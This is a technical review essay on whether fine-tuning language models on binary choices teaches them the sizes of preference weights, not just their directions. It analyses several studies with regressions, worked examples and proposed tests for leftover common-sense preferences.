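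Completeness is the probability that the model answers with one of the letters offered. Label neutrality, which the researchers call reflexivity, compares the probabilities of "A" and "B" when both options are identical. A neutral model would give the two letters equal probability. Independence of irrelevant alternatives tests whether the odds of choosing one investment over another stay the same when the researchers add a third that is clearly worse than both.

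| Model, before any preference training | Completeness | Label neutrality | Independence of irrelevant alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 0.586 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.322 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.920 |

Completeness is rarely a problem, except for Llama 3.1 70B, which put about a quarter of its probability on tokens other than the answer options. The label neutrality scores look very poor, but they come from the extreme case of identical options, where only position can affect the choice.

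The third test raises more doubt about treating weights as fixed quantities. A score of 0.30 means that adding an option nobody should want changed the odds between the original two by a factor of more than five. This can't distort the estimates from the main experiments, which never include more than two options, but it suggests that weights estimated from pairs might not carry over to choices among three or more.

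These scores describe untrained models choosing investments, and training can change them. When Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with explicit penalties for position effects, its label neutrality rose to about 0.99. The preference training in the two main studies has no such penalty, but "A" should be correct about half the time, which ought to discourage answering "A" by default.

### Does a weighted sum fit at all?

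A regression returns weights even if the model doesn't choose by anything like a weighted sum. For example, a model might reject any condo above $450,000 and otherwise ignore price. The regression would give price a moderate negative weight and wrongly predict that the model prefers a $250,000 condo to an otherwise identical one at $350,000. It would make similar errors if one attribute mattered only in combination with another.

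When Reusens and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro that the user was a student on a tight budget, it chose the cheapest room every time. Price alone explained every choice, so the regression had no finite solution and they could not estimate willingness to pay for anything. A prior would have produced finite weights, but those for the view and the minibar would have meant very little.

In one experiment, Atkinson and colleagues kept only models with a choice fit of at least 0.9, which they take to ensure that the true decision process is close to linear. This is good evidence, but slightly indirect, because when attribute values are random and independent, an estimated weight is roughly an attribute's average effect. These averages can match the target weights even if the model doesn't follow a weighted sum on particular pairs.

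The basic check is to predict choices left out of the regression. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, asked four families of models to choose between drugs, policies or software packages, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. They estimated weights from 400 problems and used those weights to predict choices on another 100. The predictions matched 80.4% of the choices. A rule that gave all four attributes equal weight was 11% less accurate, and one that counted the attributes on which each option was better was 17% less accurate.

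The models' inconsistency limits how well any rule can predict their answers. When Freedman and Toni repeated a problem, either unchanged or with the options or attributes in a different order, two answers agreed only 73% of the time. At that level of agreement, a rule that uses only the contents of the two options could predict at most about 84% of the answers. The weighted sum predicted 80.4%, so it captured most of what was predictable.

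They also tested the weights by intervention. In one setting, where GPT-5-mini chose between drugs, they set one attribute at a time to "medium" for both options or removed it from the prompt. This changed more of the model's choices when the regression had ranked the attribute as more important.

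## What fine-tuning on choices teaches, and how precisely

To choose well for Jason Bourne, a model has to work out trade-offs such as how many feet of hose a decibel is worth. It has only the prompts and the A or B answers to learn from, and the prompts don't give the ranges of the attributes.

### How one letter changes several weights

Fine-tuning scores the model on each example by its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the right letter. The loss is 0.11 if the model gave the right letter a probability of 90%, and 2.8 if it gave it 6%. Each training step adjusts the parameters to lower the loss.

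The effect is easiest to see in a linear chooser, a learner whose only parameters are its attribute weights. Its log-odds for A are z = w₁d₁ + … + wₖdₖ, where the d's are the scaled differences between the two options, and the logistic choice rule turns z into p, the chooser's probability of taking A. Let y be 1 if the right answer is A and 0 if it is B. One training step changes each weight by

Δwᵢ = η (y − p) dᵢ

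The term (y − p) is the prediction error, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. An attribute's weight doesn't change when the options don't differ on that attribute, and a confident wrong answer changes the weights much more than a confident right one.

Suppose a linear chooser starts with common-sense weights of +3.5 for floor area, +2 for ceiling height and −5 for price, and trains on three of Vera's choices with η = 1. (These are the native weights from Vera's table divided by 20, to put them in units of log-odds. On the same scale, her target weights are −2, −5 and −1.)

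| Differences, A − B (floor, ceiling, price) | Model's P(A) | Vera's choice | Error | Floor change | Ceiling change | Price change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5, +0.5, 0 | 0.94 | B | −0.94 | −0.47 | −0.47 | 0 |
| +0.5, −0.5, −0.25 | 0.88 | A | +0.12 | +0.06 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| +0.25, −0.5, +0.5 | 0.07 | A | +0.93 | +0.23 | −0.47 | +0.47 |
| Total | | | | −0.18 | −1.00 | +0.44 |

All three totals point towards the target weights, but some individual steps don't. The second and third choices push the floor weight up, away from its target, because Vera took the larger condo for its low ceiling. With enough varied pairs, these accidental pushes cancel, while the pushes on the ceiling weight keep going in the same direction.

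By default, a linear chooser learns the sizes of the preference weights along with their directions. If all its weights start at zero, it gives each option in every pair a 50% probability. Every error is therefore equally large, and the average initial update to each weight is roughly proportional to the target weight.

The program that chooses for Vera never makes a random choice, so nothing limits the overall size of the chooser's weights, just as in the unpenalised regression of the previous section. *ResponseRank* (2025), a study of teaching models the strength of preferences as well as their order, notes that labels like these could in theory push the learned differences in utility towards infinity. In practice training stops long before that, and the ratios between the weights keep improving until then. A pair that the model gets right with log-odds of 10 leaves an error of about 0.00005,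 whereas log-odds of 0.5 leave an error of 0.38. Later in training, nearly all the learning therefore comes from mistakes and from close pairs, which are the most informative about the weights' relative sizes.

Fine-tuning a language model uses the same error (y − p), but multiplies it by each internal parameter's effect on the log-odds instead of by an attribute difference. None of these parameters is "the noise weight". Training reinforces any computation that produces the right letters, and a weighted sum is only one of them.

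### Other ways to get the letters right

A model could memorize the training pairs instead of learning the weights. Exact recall would not help with new pairs, but the model could choose between two new vacuums by reusing the answer from the most similar pair it remembered. Although it would make many mistakes, a regression on its answers would average over them and could find weights roughly similar to the true ones.

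The model could also learn only the attribute that matters most to each character and ignore the other four. For Bourne, that attribute is filtration, with a weight of −90, so choosing the vacuum that filters worse would usually give the right answer.

Or it could learn a direction for each attribute and little else. This seems a more natural shortcut for a language model than for a linear chooser, because "Bourne likes noisy vacuums with long hoses" is the sort of thing people write, and a network trained on their writing may already have a convenient way to represent it. Text that gives a hose 0.75 times the importance of noise is much rarer. (This is speculation about why the shortcut might appeal; the choice data alone can't show how a network stores what it learned.)

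Atkinson and colleagues point out that the task also requires skills that aren't specific to any one character, such as recognising what the prompt asks for and moving information about preferences to the position where the model answers. They later used this by freezing a model already trained on 100 characters and training a very small set of new parameters for one unfamiliar character. This training took 24 steps, or 768 choices at their usual batch size. Many of these additions reached a choice fit of at least 0.9, but the researchers kept only the ones that did, so the typical result may have been lower.

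### Choice fit in the two main studies

Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned each model with OpenAI's default settings, making three passes through the 5,000 examples in batches of ten, for a total of 1,500 updates. The correlation between the learned weights and the target weights was 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. This difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

These figures leave a fair amount of error in individual weights. On the scale from −100 to 100, predictions of the targets from the learned weights would typically be off by about 30 points, compared with 58 for guessing zero every time. With an error that large, a learned weight of 50 is compatible with a target of 20 or 80, though part of the error comes from estimating the learned weights from only 50 choices.

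In a later online summary, Plunkett and colleagues mention that they found similar results when they left out the characters and told the model to make its own choices. So the learning doesn't seem to depend on having a label like Macbeth or Thor to attach the weights to.

Atkinson and colleagues trained open models on the same kind of characters, but with low-rank adapters instead of adjusting the whole network. An adapter freezes each original parameter matrix and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, and training changes only the thin ones. A 5,000 by 5,000 matrix has 25 million numbers. An adapter of rank 8, the size they used, adds a 5,000 by 8 matrix and an 8 by 5,000 matrix, which have 80,000 numbers in total. They attached adapters to all the main matrices in every layer and trained on each choice once, in batches of 32.

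With the same fine-tuning, five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, all eventually reached a choice fit of about 0.9, and the small ones got there quickly. Together with GPT-4o mini's result, this suggests that learning the weights requires little of the extra capability that large models have. Larger models do seem to be much better at reporting the weights, though.

For their closer analysis, the researchers tried 15 combinations of training settings on the 32-billion-parameter model and kept the one with the best combined choice fit and report accuracy. Its choice fit was 0.82 at checkpoint 1000 and 0.92 at checkpoint 3000. If the checkpoint numbers count training steps, as they appear to, the model had been trained on about 320 choices per character by the first checkpoint and 960 by the second. GPT-4o reached 0.84 with 50 choices per character, each repeated three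 times. These results don't establish that GPT-4o learns several times faster, because the two groups measure choice fit differently. Also, the learning rate in the Qwen3 recipe climbs gradually over the first 1,600 steps, so the early checkpoint probably came before it reached its full value.

The Qwen3 model never reasoned in writing during training. When the researchers let it reason in writing at test time, its choice fit at the end of training was about as high as without the reasoning. Some runs with Gemma-4 31B also reached a choice fit of at least 0.9, so the result is probably not specific to Qwen3.

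### Training a model to a chosen level of risk aversion

Buchanan and Foster approached the question from economics and got much more precise results, with a different kind of training signal. They wanted to know whether an investor could give a model her own attitude to risk. They wrote her utility for a portfolio as

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where μ is the expected return in percent, σ is the standard deviation of the return, and β says how strongly she dislikes risk. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B towards two values of β and estimated the result from its choices on new pairs of portfolios.

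The last column below illustrates β by showing how much extra return it would take for each model to switch from a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation to one with a 40% standard deviation. These figures are calculated from the formula and the estimates.

| Model | Target β | Learned β | Extra return wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 0.009 | about 8 points |
| Trained to be moderately cautious | 0.0045 | 0.00456 | 3.6 points |
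| Trained to be almost indifferent to risk | 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.06 points |

If the model had learned the target values exactly, the last two figures would be 3.5 and 0.07. Buchanan and Foster write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals of their estimates, but the estimates are about 3.5 and 4 of their reported standard errors from the targets, well outside those intervals. The errors are tiny in practical terms, though, and few people would mind an adviser who was off by a tenth of a percentage point.

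This experiment is a good test of whether fine-tuning can teach the magnitudes of preference weights, because their directions didn't need to change. The starting model already favored higher return and lower risk, as did both target investors.

The training signal, however, carried more information than a letter. For each pair, the researchers calculated the log-odds with which the investor should prefer A and penalised the model for any difference from that number. In the linear chooser, the change to each weight is then proportional to (z* − z)dᵢ, where z* is the target log-odds. If Vera prefers A by 35 points in one pair of condos and by 1 point in another, the training letter would be "A" both times, but the target log-odds would be 1.75 and 0.05 (with the noise setting s = 20 used earlier). Because the target reflects how close each decision was, training corrects the model when it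 is too sure of a right answer as well as when it is wrong.

They also included thousands of pairs between which the investor would be exactly indifferent. Such pairs are very informative about the trade-off between risk and return, and the random pairs in the other two studies would include hardly any of them. There was also only one trade-off to learn, compared with 400 in the experiments with characters (four ratios for each of 100 sets of five weights). So a fine-tuned model can hold an accurate magnitude and act on it in new choices, but it is not yet known whether it can learn one from letters alone.

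### How far directions alone would go

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a review of the evidence on self-knowledge in language models, takes the correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 as confirmation that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had internalised the target weights. Plunkett and colleagues describe the result similarly. Their online summary gives the example of a model trained to weigh a condo's square footage 2.3 times as much as its natural light.

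A model that knew none of those ratios, but followed a direction-only rule with every direction right, would score the 0.87 mentioned earlier. To see why, take target weights drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, which is the same as −100 to 100 apart from the units, and let the model's weights be +1 or −1. The product of a target weight and its direction is just the weight's absolute value, so the correlation is the average absolute value divided by the standard deviation of the weights:

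r = 0.5 / 0.577 = 0.866

GPT-4o scored slightly below this and GPT-4o mini slightly above it.

The correlation also gives a rough idea of how often the two rules would choose alike. Think of each list of weights as an arrow in a space with one dimension per attribute. A correlation of c then corresponds to an angle of arccos(c) between the arrows, and if the differences between options point in all directions equally often,

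agreement = 1 − arccos(c) / π

For c = 0.866 the angle is 30 degrees, and the agreement is five pairs in six, or about 83%. (The attribute differences in these experiments don't point in all directions quite equally, and c varies between characters, so the true figure could be a point or two different.)

This fits Dawes's argument about unoptimised weights. He described the problem of choosing weights as having a "flat maximum". His simplest example compares two rules, X + 2Y and 2X + Y, for two unrelated attributes. The rules' outputs have a correlation of 0.80, even though each rule gives double weight to a different attribute.

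In one study Dawes reviewed, researchers used ten variables to predict the grades of 90 graduate students. Predictions using weights with the right signs and random sizes had an average correlation of 0.51 with the actual grades, and equal weights reached 0.60. Weights fitted by regression reached 0.57 on students left out of the fitting, because there was too little data to estimate them well. Dawes advised having 15 or 20 observations per variable before expecting fitted weights to beat equal ones. Plunkett and colleagues' training data has only ten choices per weight, but that may be enough because the characters' choices depend only on the five attributes, whereas grades depend on many things besides the ten variables.

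The same calculation works for other shortcuts. The table assumes that the model follows each rule perfectly and that researchers can measure its weights without error. The table's third column uses Atkinson and colleagues' rescaled weights.

| What the model knows about each character | Correlation, original weights | Correlation, rescaled weights | Agreement with the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
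| The most important attribute and its direction | 0.65 | 0.65 | about 72% |
| All five directions | 0.87 | 0.88 | about 83% |
| All five directions, and which weights are small enough to ignore | 0.94 | 0.95 | about 89% |
| All five weights | 1 | 1 | 100% |

In the third row, the model ignores any attribute whose weight is below a third of the maximum and treats the others as equally important. This very crude knowledge of the weights' sizes closes more than half of the gap between the score from knowing only their directions and a perfect score.

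The published results comfortably exclude the first shortcut. A model that attended only to each character's favourite attribute could not get near 0.84.

### Why 0.84 to 0.87 doesn't settle the matter

The benchmark of 0.866 assumes perfect measurement. By the rough calculation in the previous section, estimation errors limit even a perfect model to about 0.94, and the same errors would lower a direction-only model's score to about 0.81. Both GPT-4o models scored higher than that. This is only weak evidence that they learned magnitudes, because the 0.94 is an estimate and a slightly more accurate regression would raise the direction-only score to 0.83.

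A model could also score in this range without using a shortcut. The model had to learn each character's weights from 50 choices, and a learner that used the simple averaging from that calculation would end up at about 0.94. Researchers then estimate the learned weights from 50 more choices, which loses about as much accuracy again and brings the score to about 0.88 (0.94 × 0.94). A model that learned sizes and directions together, as well as a simple method can from 50 choices, would thus score almost the same as GPT-4o mini did.

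So the published numbers are compatible with two quite different models. One has learned the direction of every weight but none of the sizes, and the regression happens to measure it unusually well. The other has learned all five weights approximately. The second seems more likely, partly because the first must have every direction right, including those of weights near zero, which rarely affect a choice and are the hardest to learn. A direction-only model that got a few of those wrong would score even lower.

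The Qwen3 results are a little more informative. Rescaling moves the direction-only benchmark to about 0.88, and averaging one correlation per character, as Atkinson and colleagues do, may move it by another 0.01 or so. (For one character in 16, all five weights have the same sign, so a direction-only rule's weights don't vary and no correlation can be calculated.) Their estimates use 16 choices per character, so measurement error should put a direction-only model's score well below the benchmark. Such a model could get about 0.82, the result at checkpoint 1000, but the 0.92 at checkpoint 3000 is hard to explain unless the model has learned something about the sizes of the weights.

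How much the network learned about the weights is less clear, because its score of 0.92 is below the 0.95 for a model that only sorts attributes into liked, disliked and unimportant. The rise from 0.82 to 0.92 might mean the network learned the directions of the weights first and their sizes later. It might equally have started with a rough version of the full weights and gradually refined it, as a linear chooser would. The scores of about 0.9 across the different sizes of Qwen3 come from 32 characters and are too close to the benchmark to be strong evidence either way.

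### Tests that would separate sizes from directions

The simplest test is to count how often the trained model picks the option that the program would pick for the character, over all 5,000 new pairs. This requires no regression, so estimation error doesn't affect the count. A direction-only model can't do much better than 83 or 84%, so an accuracy of 90% would rule it out. Plunkett and colleagues report only the correlation, but they have published their data, so anyone could do the count.

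A second test correlates the absolute values of the learned and target weights. A model that learned only the direction of each preference treats every attribute as equally important, so its absolute weights differ only by measurement error and the correlation should be near zero. With 500 weights, a correlation above about 0.1 would be evidence that the model had learned something about size. Even a perfect model would reach only roughly 0.8 with 50 choices per character, because absolute weights are half as spread out as signed ones but have the same estimation error.

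In this second test, uncertainty about directions can look like learned sizes. Suppose a model represents only directions but is uncertain about some of them. It will probably be least certain about the attributes with small target weights, because they made so little difference in training, and it may then act as if those attributes hardly matter. Longer training could help distinguish the two cases. As the model became certain of every direction, its weights should move towards equality if it had learned only directions, and towards the targets if it had learned the sizes.

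The most decisive test uses pairs where the true rule and the direction-only rule choose differently. Here is one for Bourne, with the same invented weights as before. Compared with vacuum Y, vacuum X has 280 air watts more suction, is 10 decibels louder and holds 2.5 gallons more dirt. Its hose is 3.5 feet shorter and its filtration is one percentage point lower.

| Attribute | Scaled difference (X − Y) | Target weight | True contribution | Direction-only contribution |
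|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suction power | +0.4 | −35 | −14 | −0.4 |
| Noise | +0.5 | +80 | +40 | +0.5 |
| Dirt capacity | +0.5 | −10 | −5 | −0.5 |
| Hose reach | −0.1 | +60 | −6 | −0.1 |
| Filtration | −0.1 | −90 | +9 | +0.1 |
| Total | | | +24 | −0.4 |

Bourne chooses X, mainly because of the noise. A model that has learned only which features he likes and dislikes chooses Y, because it gives the extra suction and dirt capacity, which count against X, as much weight as the noise.

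On a set of such pairs, a model with the right weights would always agree with Bourne, and a direction-only model never would. Random mistakes would move both agreement rates towards 50%, but could not push the direction-only model's rate above it. The results would therefore be much harder to confuse with measurement error than a correlation is. About one random pair in six is of this kind, so Plunkett and colleagues' existing data should contain more than 800. In many of these, the true rule will favour one option only narrowly, so it would be sensible to set those aside or generate new pairs with wide margins like this one.

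A model that ignored dirt capacity and weighted the other four attributes equally would also choose X in Bourne's pair, with a total of +0.1, so the pair can't distinguish such a model from one with the full weights. To do that, researchers would need pairs where the choice depends on the difference in weight between two attributes Bourne cares about. For instance, one vacuum could be louder by 0.3 of the range but have a hose shorter by 0.35. The true rule favours that vacuum by 3 points, but equal weights would favour the other.

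## How much common sense survives training

GPT-4o's learned weights don't match the target weights exactly, and its old preferences may account for some of the difference. In a footnote, Plunkett and colleagues say the deviations plausibly reflect common-sense biases, such as the belief that most people would prefer a larger condo.

Leftover common sense matters most when researchers ask a model for its weights. If the model's choices for Vera are still partly those of an ordinary buyer, it can describe them partly right just by describing an ordinary buyer. The choice fit limits how well this could work. If the target and native weights are unrelated and the choice fit is c, then the correlation between the learned and native weights can be at most

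√(1 − c²)

This is 0.54 for GPT-4o, whose choice fit is 0.84, and 0.49 for GPT-4o mini. The trained models' reported weights correlated with their learned weights at 0.54 and 0.50. The near-match is a coincidence, but it means that, in the worst case, a model that knew its old preferences perfectly and the new ones not at all could have described its choices about as well as the trained models did.

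### Asking the untrained models to guess

To check for this, Plunkett and colleagues gave the starting models the same prompts that ask for weights, including the character's name and a pair of options. They then compared the answers with the weights the trained models used in their choices.

| Correlation with the learned weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model's reported weights | 0.54 (0.47 to 0.62) | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.59) |
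| Starting model's stated weights | 0.10 (0.02 to 0.19) | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.08) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% highest-density intervals, the narrowest ranges that contain 95% of the probability given the data.

Before training, a model's answer is a guess based on general knowledge of condos, buyers and Macbeth. GPT-4o's guesses account for 1% of the variation in the learned weights, while its reports after training account for 29%. So the trained models were not just reporting common preferences or repeating weights from a buying guide in their original training data.

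The interval for GPT-4o narrowly excludes zero, which could reflect a trace of common sense or just chance in the random draw. The starting model's guess may happen to correlate slightly with the target weights, typically by about 0.045 in either direction, and a model that learned the targets would show most of that correlation too. Comparing the guess with the target weights would show how much of the 0.10 is due to chance.

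### Stated preferences and actual choices

The control is a very good test of whether a verbal guess could succeed. It is a weaker test of how much of the old preferences remains in the choices, because a model's stated preferences can differ from the ones it acts on. For example, a model might say before training that noise matters a good deal in a hotel, but ignore noise when it chooses one.

In another experiment, Plunkett and colleagues had the preference-trained models choose for 100 characters whose tastes had never appeared in training, then asked the models for the weights. The stated weights correlated with the weights behind the choices at only 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o mini.

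If the starting models' statements match their choices equally well, and a guess can match the learned weights only through the native weights, then the correlations multiply. A correlation of 0.10 between GPT-4o's guess and its learned weights would imply a correlation of about 0.22 between its native and learned weights (0.46 × 0.22 ≈ 0.10).

| Correlation of native with learned weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
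|---|---|---|
| Implied by the control | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Implied by the top of the control's interval | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Maximum allowed by the choice fit | 0.54 | 0.49 |

The target weights leave about 29% of the variation in GPT-4o's learned weights unexplained. Measurement error accounts for about 11 percentage points of that, by the rough calculation in the section on estimating weights, and the other 18 are real error. A native correlation of 0.22 would explain 5 of those 18 points, and one of 0.41 would explain 17. Given the control's results, common sense could therefore be a minor source of GPT-4o's mistakes or nearly the only one. For GPT-4o mini, common sense could explain at most about 4 points out of 13.

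These numbers are only approximate, since the 0.46 and 0.40 come from different characters and from models that had already had preference training.

### A regression with two predictors

A better test would skip the stated weights. Researchers would estimate the starting model's weights from its choices, in the same way as the trained model's, and then fit

learned weight = a × target weight + b × native weight + error

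over all the attributes. The coefficient b measures how far the learned weights still lean towards the old preferences once the target weights are taken into account.

Vera's invented weights show how this works. The best-fitting coefficients are a = 1.09 and b = 0.24.

| Attribute | Target | Native | Learned | Fitted: 1.09 × target + 0.24 × native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −40 | +70 | −25 | −27 |
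| Ceiling height | −100 | +40 | −100 | −99 |
| Price | −20 | −100 | −45 | −46 |

With the target weights alone, the best fit would miss the learned weight for floor area by 15 points and the one for price by 25. Adding the native weights brings every error down to 2 points or less. (Two coefficients can hardly fail to fit three numbers fairly well, so this is only an illustration.)

Some common sense survives training, even though the plain correlation between Vera's learned and native weights is −0.10. The correlation is negative because Vera's tastes conflict with common sense and the model has learned most of them. The regression finds a positive b because it separates what the model learned about Vera from the influence of its old preferences.

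With 500 random weights, the targets would hardly correlate with the native weights, so the plain correlation would be less misleading. The regression would still be more precise, because the targets explain most of the variation that would otherwise count as noise. With GPT-4o's choice fit and all lists rescaled to the same spread, the standard error of b would be about 0.02, while the corresponding uncertainty from the verbal control is about 0.09 after dividing by 0.46.

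The native weights need careful measurement, because errors in them make b too small. If only 80% of the variation in the estimated native weights is real, b will come out about 20% too low. The estimates should also come from pairs shown in both orders, to cancel position bias.

Atkinson and colleagues have done part of this analysis. For each of 100 characters, they inferred weights from the starting Qwen3-32B's choices and correlated them with the weights behind the model's choices at checkpoint 1000. They used the correlations to colour the points of a scatter plot but did not report an average. A correlation over five attributes is weak evidence about a single character, but an average over 100 characters would be quite informative.

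### What to expect during training

A linear chooser that begins with common-sense weights shows why some of them might remain. Suppose it trains on exact log-odds, as in Buchanan and Foster's experiment on risk, with attribute differences that are uncorrelated and equally spread. Each step then removes, on average, the same fraction of the distance between the current weights and the targets. At any moment the weights are a blend:

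current weights = (1 − k) × target weights + k × native weights

The leftover share k starts at 1 and shrinks steadily. If 100 steps halve it, 300 steps leave an eighth.

Training on letters is less simple, partly because the prediction error can never exceed 1. A starting model that is very sure of its common-sense choices therefore takes longer to correct than one that only slightly favors them. Either way, b should be high at early checkpoints and fall during training. If b levelled off well above zero, that would suggest something was preserving the old preferences, and longer training might not remove them.

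Running the regression at each checkpoint would also help explain the early report accuracy in Atkinson and colleagues' results. At checkpoint 1000, Qwen3-32B had a choice fit of 0.82 and a report accuracy of 0.25. With that choice fit, the learned and native weights could have a correlation of up to 0.57. If the model were still reporting its old preferences, about as accurately as GPT-4o does for new characters, its report accuracy could reach 0.57 × 0.46, or 0.26. So in the worst case, leftover common sense could explain all of the early report accuracy. It can't explain the report accuracy of 0.83 at checkpoint 3000, where the choice fit of 0.92 limits the correlation with the native weights to 0.39.

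### Where old preferences would show

Leftover preferences are easiest to see when nothing else decides the choice. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. In separate conversations, a user asked the model to break a tie between two activities by picking one at random. The GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models more often picked the activities they had said they preferred, even when they had a clock they could have used to choose randomly.

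The same idea gives a sensitive test for preference-trained models, which is to offer them pairs that tie under the target weights. For example, suppose two condos have the same price, but condo A is 500 square feet larger and its ceiling is 0.8 feet lower. They tie under Vera's target weights because she dislikes the extra space as much as she likes the lower ceiling. Condo A is ahead by 27 points under her native weights and by 7.5 under her learned weights.

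Over many tied pairs, a model with no leftover common sense should choose its starting model's preferred option about half the time. On the rough figures above, GPT-4o would choose that option in about two out of three tied pairs if the correlation between its learned and native weights were 0.22, and in about nine out of ten if it were 0.41. In random pairs, the character's strong preferences would hide most of this difference.

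Other preference training also seems to leave traces of the starting model. *Reward models* score answers, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that published reward models differ systematically in their values depending on which model their developers started from. The researchers also trained their own reward models from different starting models, with identical data and settings, and found that the inherited biases were durable.

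The same may not happen with random weights. Ordinary preference data often agrees with a model's existing values or doesn't involve them, so training on it is less likely to change them.

Common sense could also fade for products that never appear in training. A model that has seen 100 buyers with random tastes might start to expect buyers to like unusual things. Plunkett and colleagues assume that preference training left the weights for their new characters unchanged. They could check this by comparing the choices of the starting and trained models. Some common sense probably survived, because the trained models could still partly describe how they chose for these characters. If their choices had become arbitrary, the descriptions should not have matched them.

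### What would Macbeth want?

A model may also infer preferences from what it knows about a character. Macbeth lives in a castle, so a model asked to imagine him shopping for a condo might favour large rooms and high ceilings even more than it would for an ordinary buyer. Jean Valjean, one of the new characters and the hero of *Les Misérables*, went to prison for stealing bread, so a model choosing his breakfast cereal might give extra weight to price.

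The target weights ignore the characters' stories, so knowing those stories doesn't help a guesser on average. The starting models also saw the names when they guessed, so the control covers guesses about Macbeth as well as guesses about condo buyers. For the regression, researchers would also need to include the names when measuring the native weights. If they asked the starting model to choose for "a typical buyer" instead, any ideas about Macbeth that survived training would look like random error.

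The name is redundant in the training data. Macbeth buys only condos and no other character buys them, so a model could learn weights for condos without using the buyer's name. Plunkett and colleagues' later runs without characters gave similar results, though the usual expectations about condos were still present in those models. The researchers had used characters partly because developers often train models to deny having preferences, which would have been another complication.

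### Stricter designs

For a single character, random weights can still agree or disagree with common sense quite strongly by chance. Researchers could remove this overlap by measuring the native weights n first, drawing random weights w, and then subtracting the part of w that points along n:

new target = w − (w · n / n · n) n

The dot means multiplying the two lists attribute by attribute and adding the results. The adjustment changes Vera's target weights from −40, −100 and −20 to about −20, −88 and −49. She now likes low prices more, because her old tastes opposed common sense overall and the adjustment cancels that opposition. On random pairs, the common-sense rule would then agree with her about half the time, so any clear lean towards the native weights after training would be leftover common sense. However, the targets fit only one starting model, and how well they fit depends on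 how accurately the researchers have measured its preferences.

An easier approach is to split the existing weights into those whose signs agree with common sense and those whose signs oppose it, which should give about 250 in each group. Suppose a model's learned weights are a mix of three parts target weight and one part native weight. A target weight of +60 stays at +60 if the native weight is also +60, but drops to +30 if the native weight is −60. A target weight of +10 with a native weight of −60 becomes −7.5, so the model gets the direction wrong. If no common sense remains, the model should make wrong-direction errors equally often in both groups. More of these errors among the opposed weights would be good evidence that some common sense remains, and this difference would not show up in overall choice fit.

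Invented attribute names would remove most of the model's expectations before training. A condo might have a "velm" of 4.2 and a "torsk" of 310, and neither name indicates whether buyers want more of it. The model might still favour larger numbers, so its native weights would need checking, but they should be much weaker than for price or noise. Training one model with invented names and another with real ones, on the same target weights and numbers, would show how much the real names help or hinder learning. If the model with real names did worse on attributes whose target weights oppose common sense and better on the others, common sense would be the likely reason.

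To separate the influence of the characters from that of the products, researchers could train a second model in which Thor buys the condos and Macbeth the refrigerators, with each product's weights unchanged. Any difference in the learned condo weights beyond ordinary variation between training runs would come from the buyer's name. They could also ask the original model to choose a condo for Thor, a combination absent from its training data. Whether it used the weights learned for Macbeth's condos or fell back on common sense would show if it had tied those weights to condos in general or only to Macbeth's.

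Comparing different starting models also helps, but their training examples need to differ too. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were trained on the same 5,000 choices, so they could make the same errors because they share common sense or because those choices happened to misrepresent a character's preferences. Training the second model on new pairs with the same target weights would rule out misleading examples as the explanation.

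### When common sense is useful

An experimenter may want to remove a model's common sense, but doing so would make a shopping assistant worse. Real buyers usually like low prices, and a new user has made no choices for the model to learn from.

Arcanjo and colleagues measured how long this advantage lasts. They turned a language model's guessed weights into a prior and updated it by Bayes' rule as each user's choices came in. They tested this on 100 people from each of seven datasets, holding back three of each person's choices and revealing the others one at a time.

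The guesses quickly lost much of their advantage over a prior that assumed nothing. For beer, trips in London, and American buyers' choices between petrol and electric cars, a single observed choice closed the gap in accuracy. For credit cards, Swiss intercity travel, and American car purchases, an advantage of 2 to 4 percentage points remained at the last step that all users reached.

The researchers also compared the guesses with statistical models fitted to surveys of different sizes. The guesses matched models fitted to surveys of about 6 to 40 people when scored by the probabilities given to people's actual choices. When scored by the percentage of correct predictions, they matched models fitted to surveys of at most about six people on every dataset except beer, where the figure was about 65.

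The guesses were accurate mostly because the kind of choice was known, but details about the person sometimes helped a lot. For London trips, where people could walk, cycle, drive or take public transport, the guesses were right 46.8% of the time without any information about the traveller. Adding details such as age, driving licence and car ownership raised this to 61.9%. Knowing that someone has no car helps predict how they will travel more than anything in *Macbeth* helps predict a preference for low ceilings.

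How much common sense survives depends on how confident the learner is in it. Arcanjo and colleagues also asked the language model for a plausible range around each guess, and on their Swiss travel data they had to widen these ranges about 16-fold before the learner adapted as quickly as it did with their standard prior. In a simplified case with one weight, the share of the prior left in the estimate after n choices is

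1 / (1 + nσ²i)

where σ is the prior's standard deviation and i is the information in each choice. With σ = 1 and i = 0.3, ten choices leave 25% of the prior. With a σ 16 times smaller, they leave 99%. Fine-tuning doesn't carry out this calculation, but overconfidence could slow it down in a similar way.

Wojtowicz and colleagues instead used common sense to decide which features of a choice could matter. They had a language model give reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condense the reasons into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth for movies or privacy for moral dilemmas. They turned each dimension into a direction in the space of 4,096 numbers that another model uses to represent a text. They then estimated each participant's preferences from 20 choices, using only those ten directions.

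The common-sense dimensions predicted held-out choices more accurately than ten random directions did, by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for movies. Random directions are a rather weak baseline, so the researchers also tried the ten directions along which the texts varied most, which a standard statistical method finds without any information about people's reasons. The common-sense dimensions did better than these for dilemmas but only about as well for movies, so the gain for movies may owe little to common sense.

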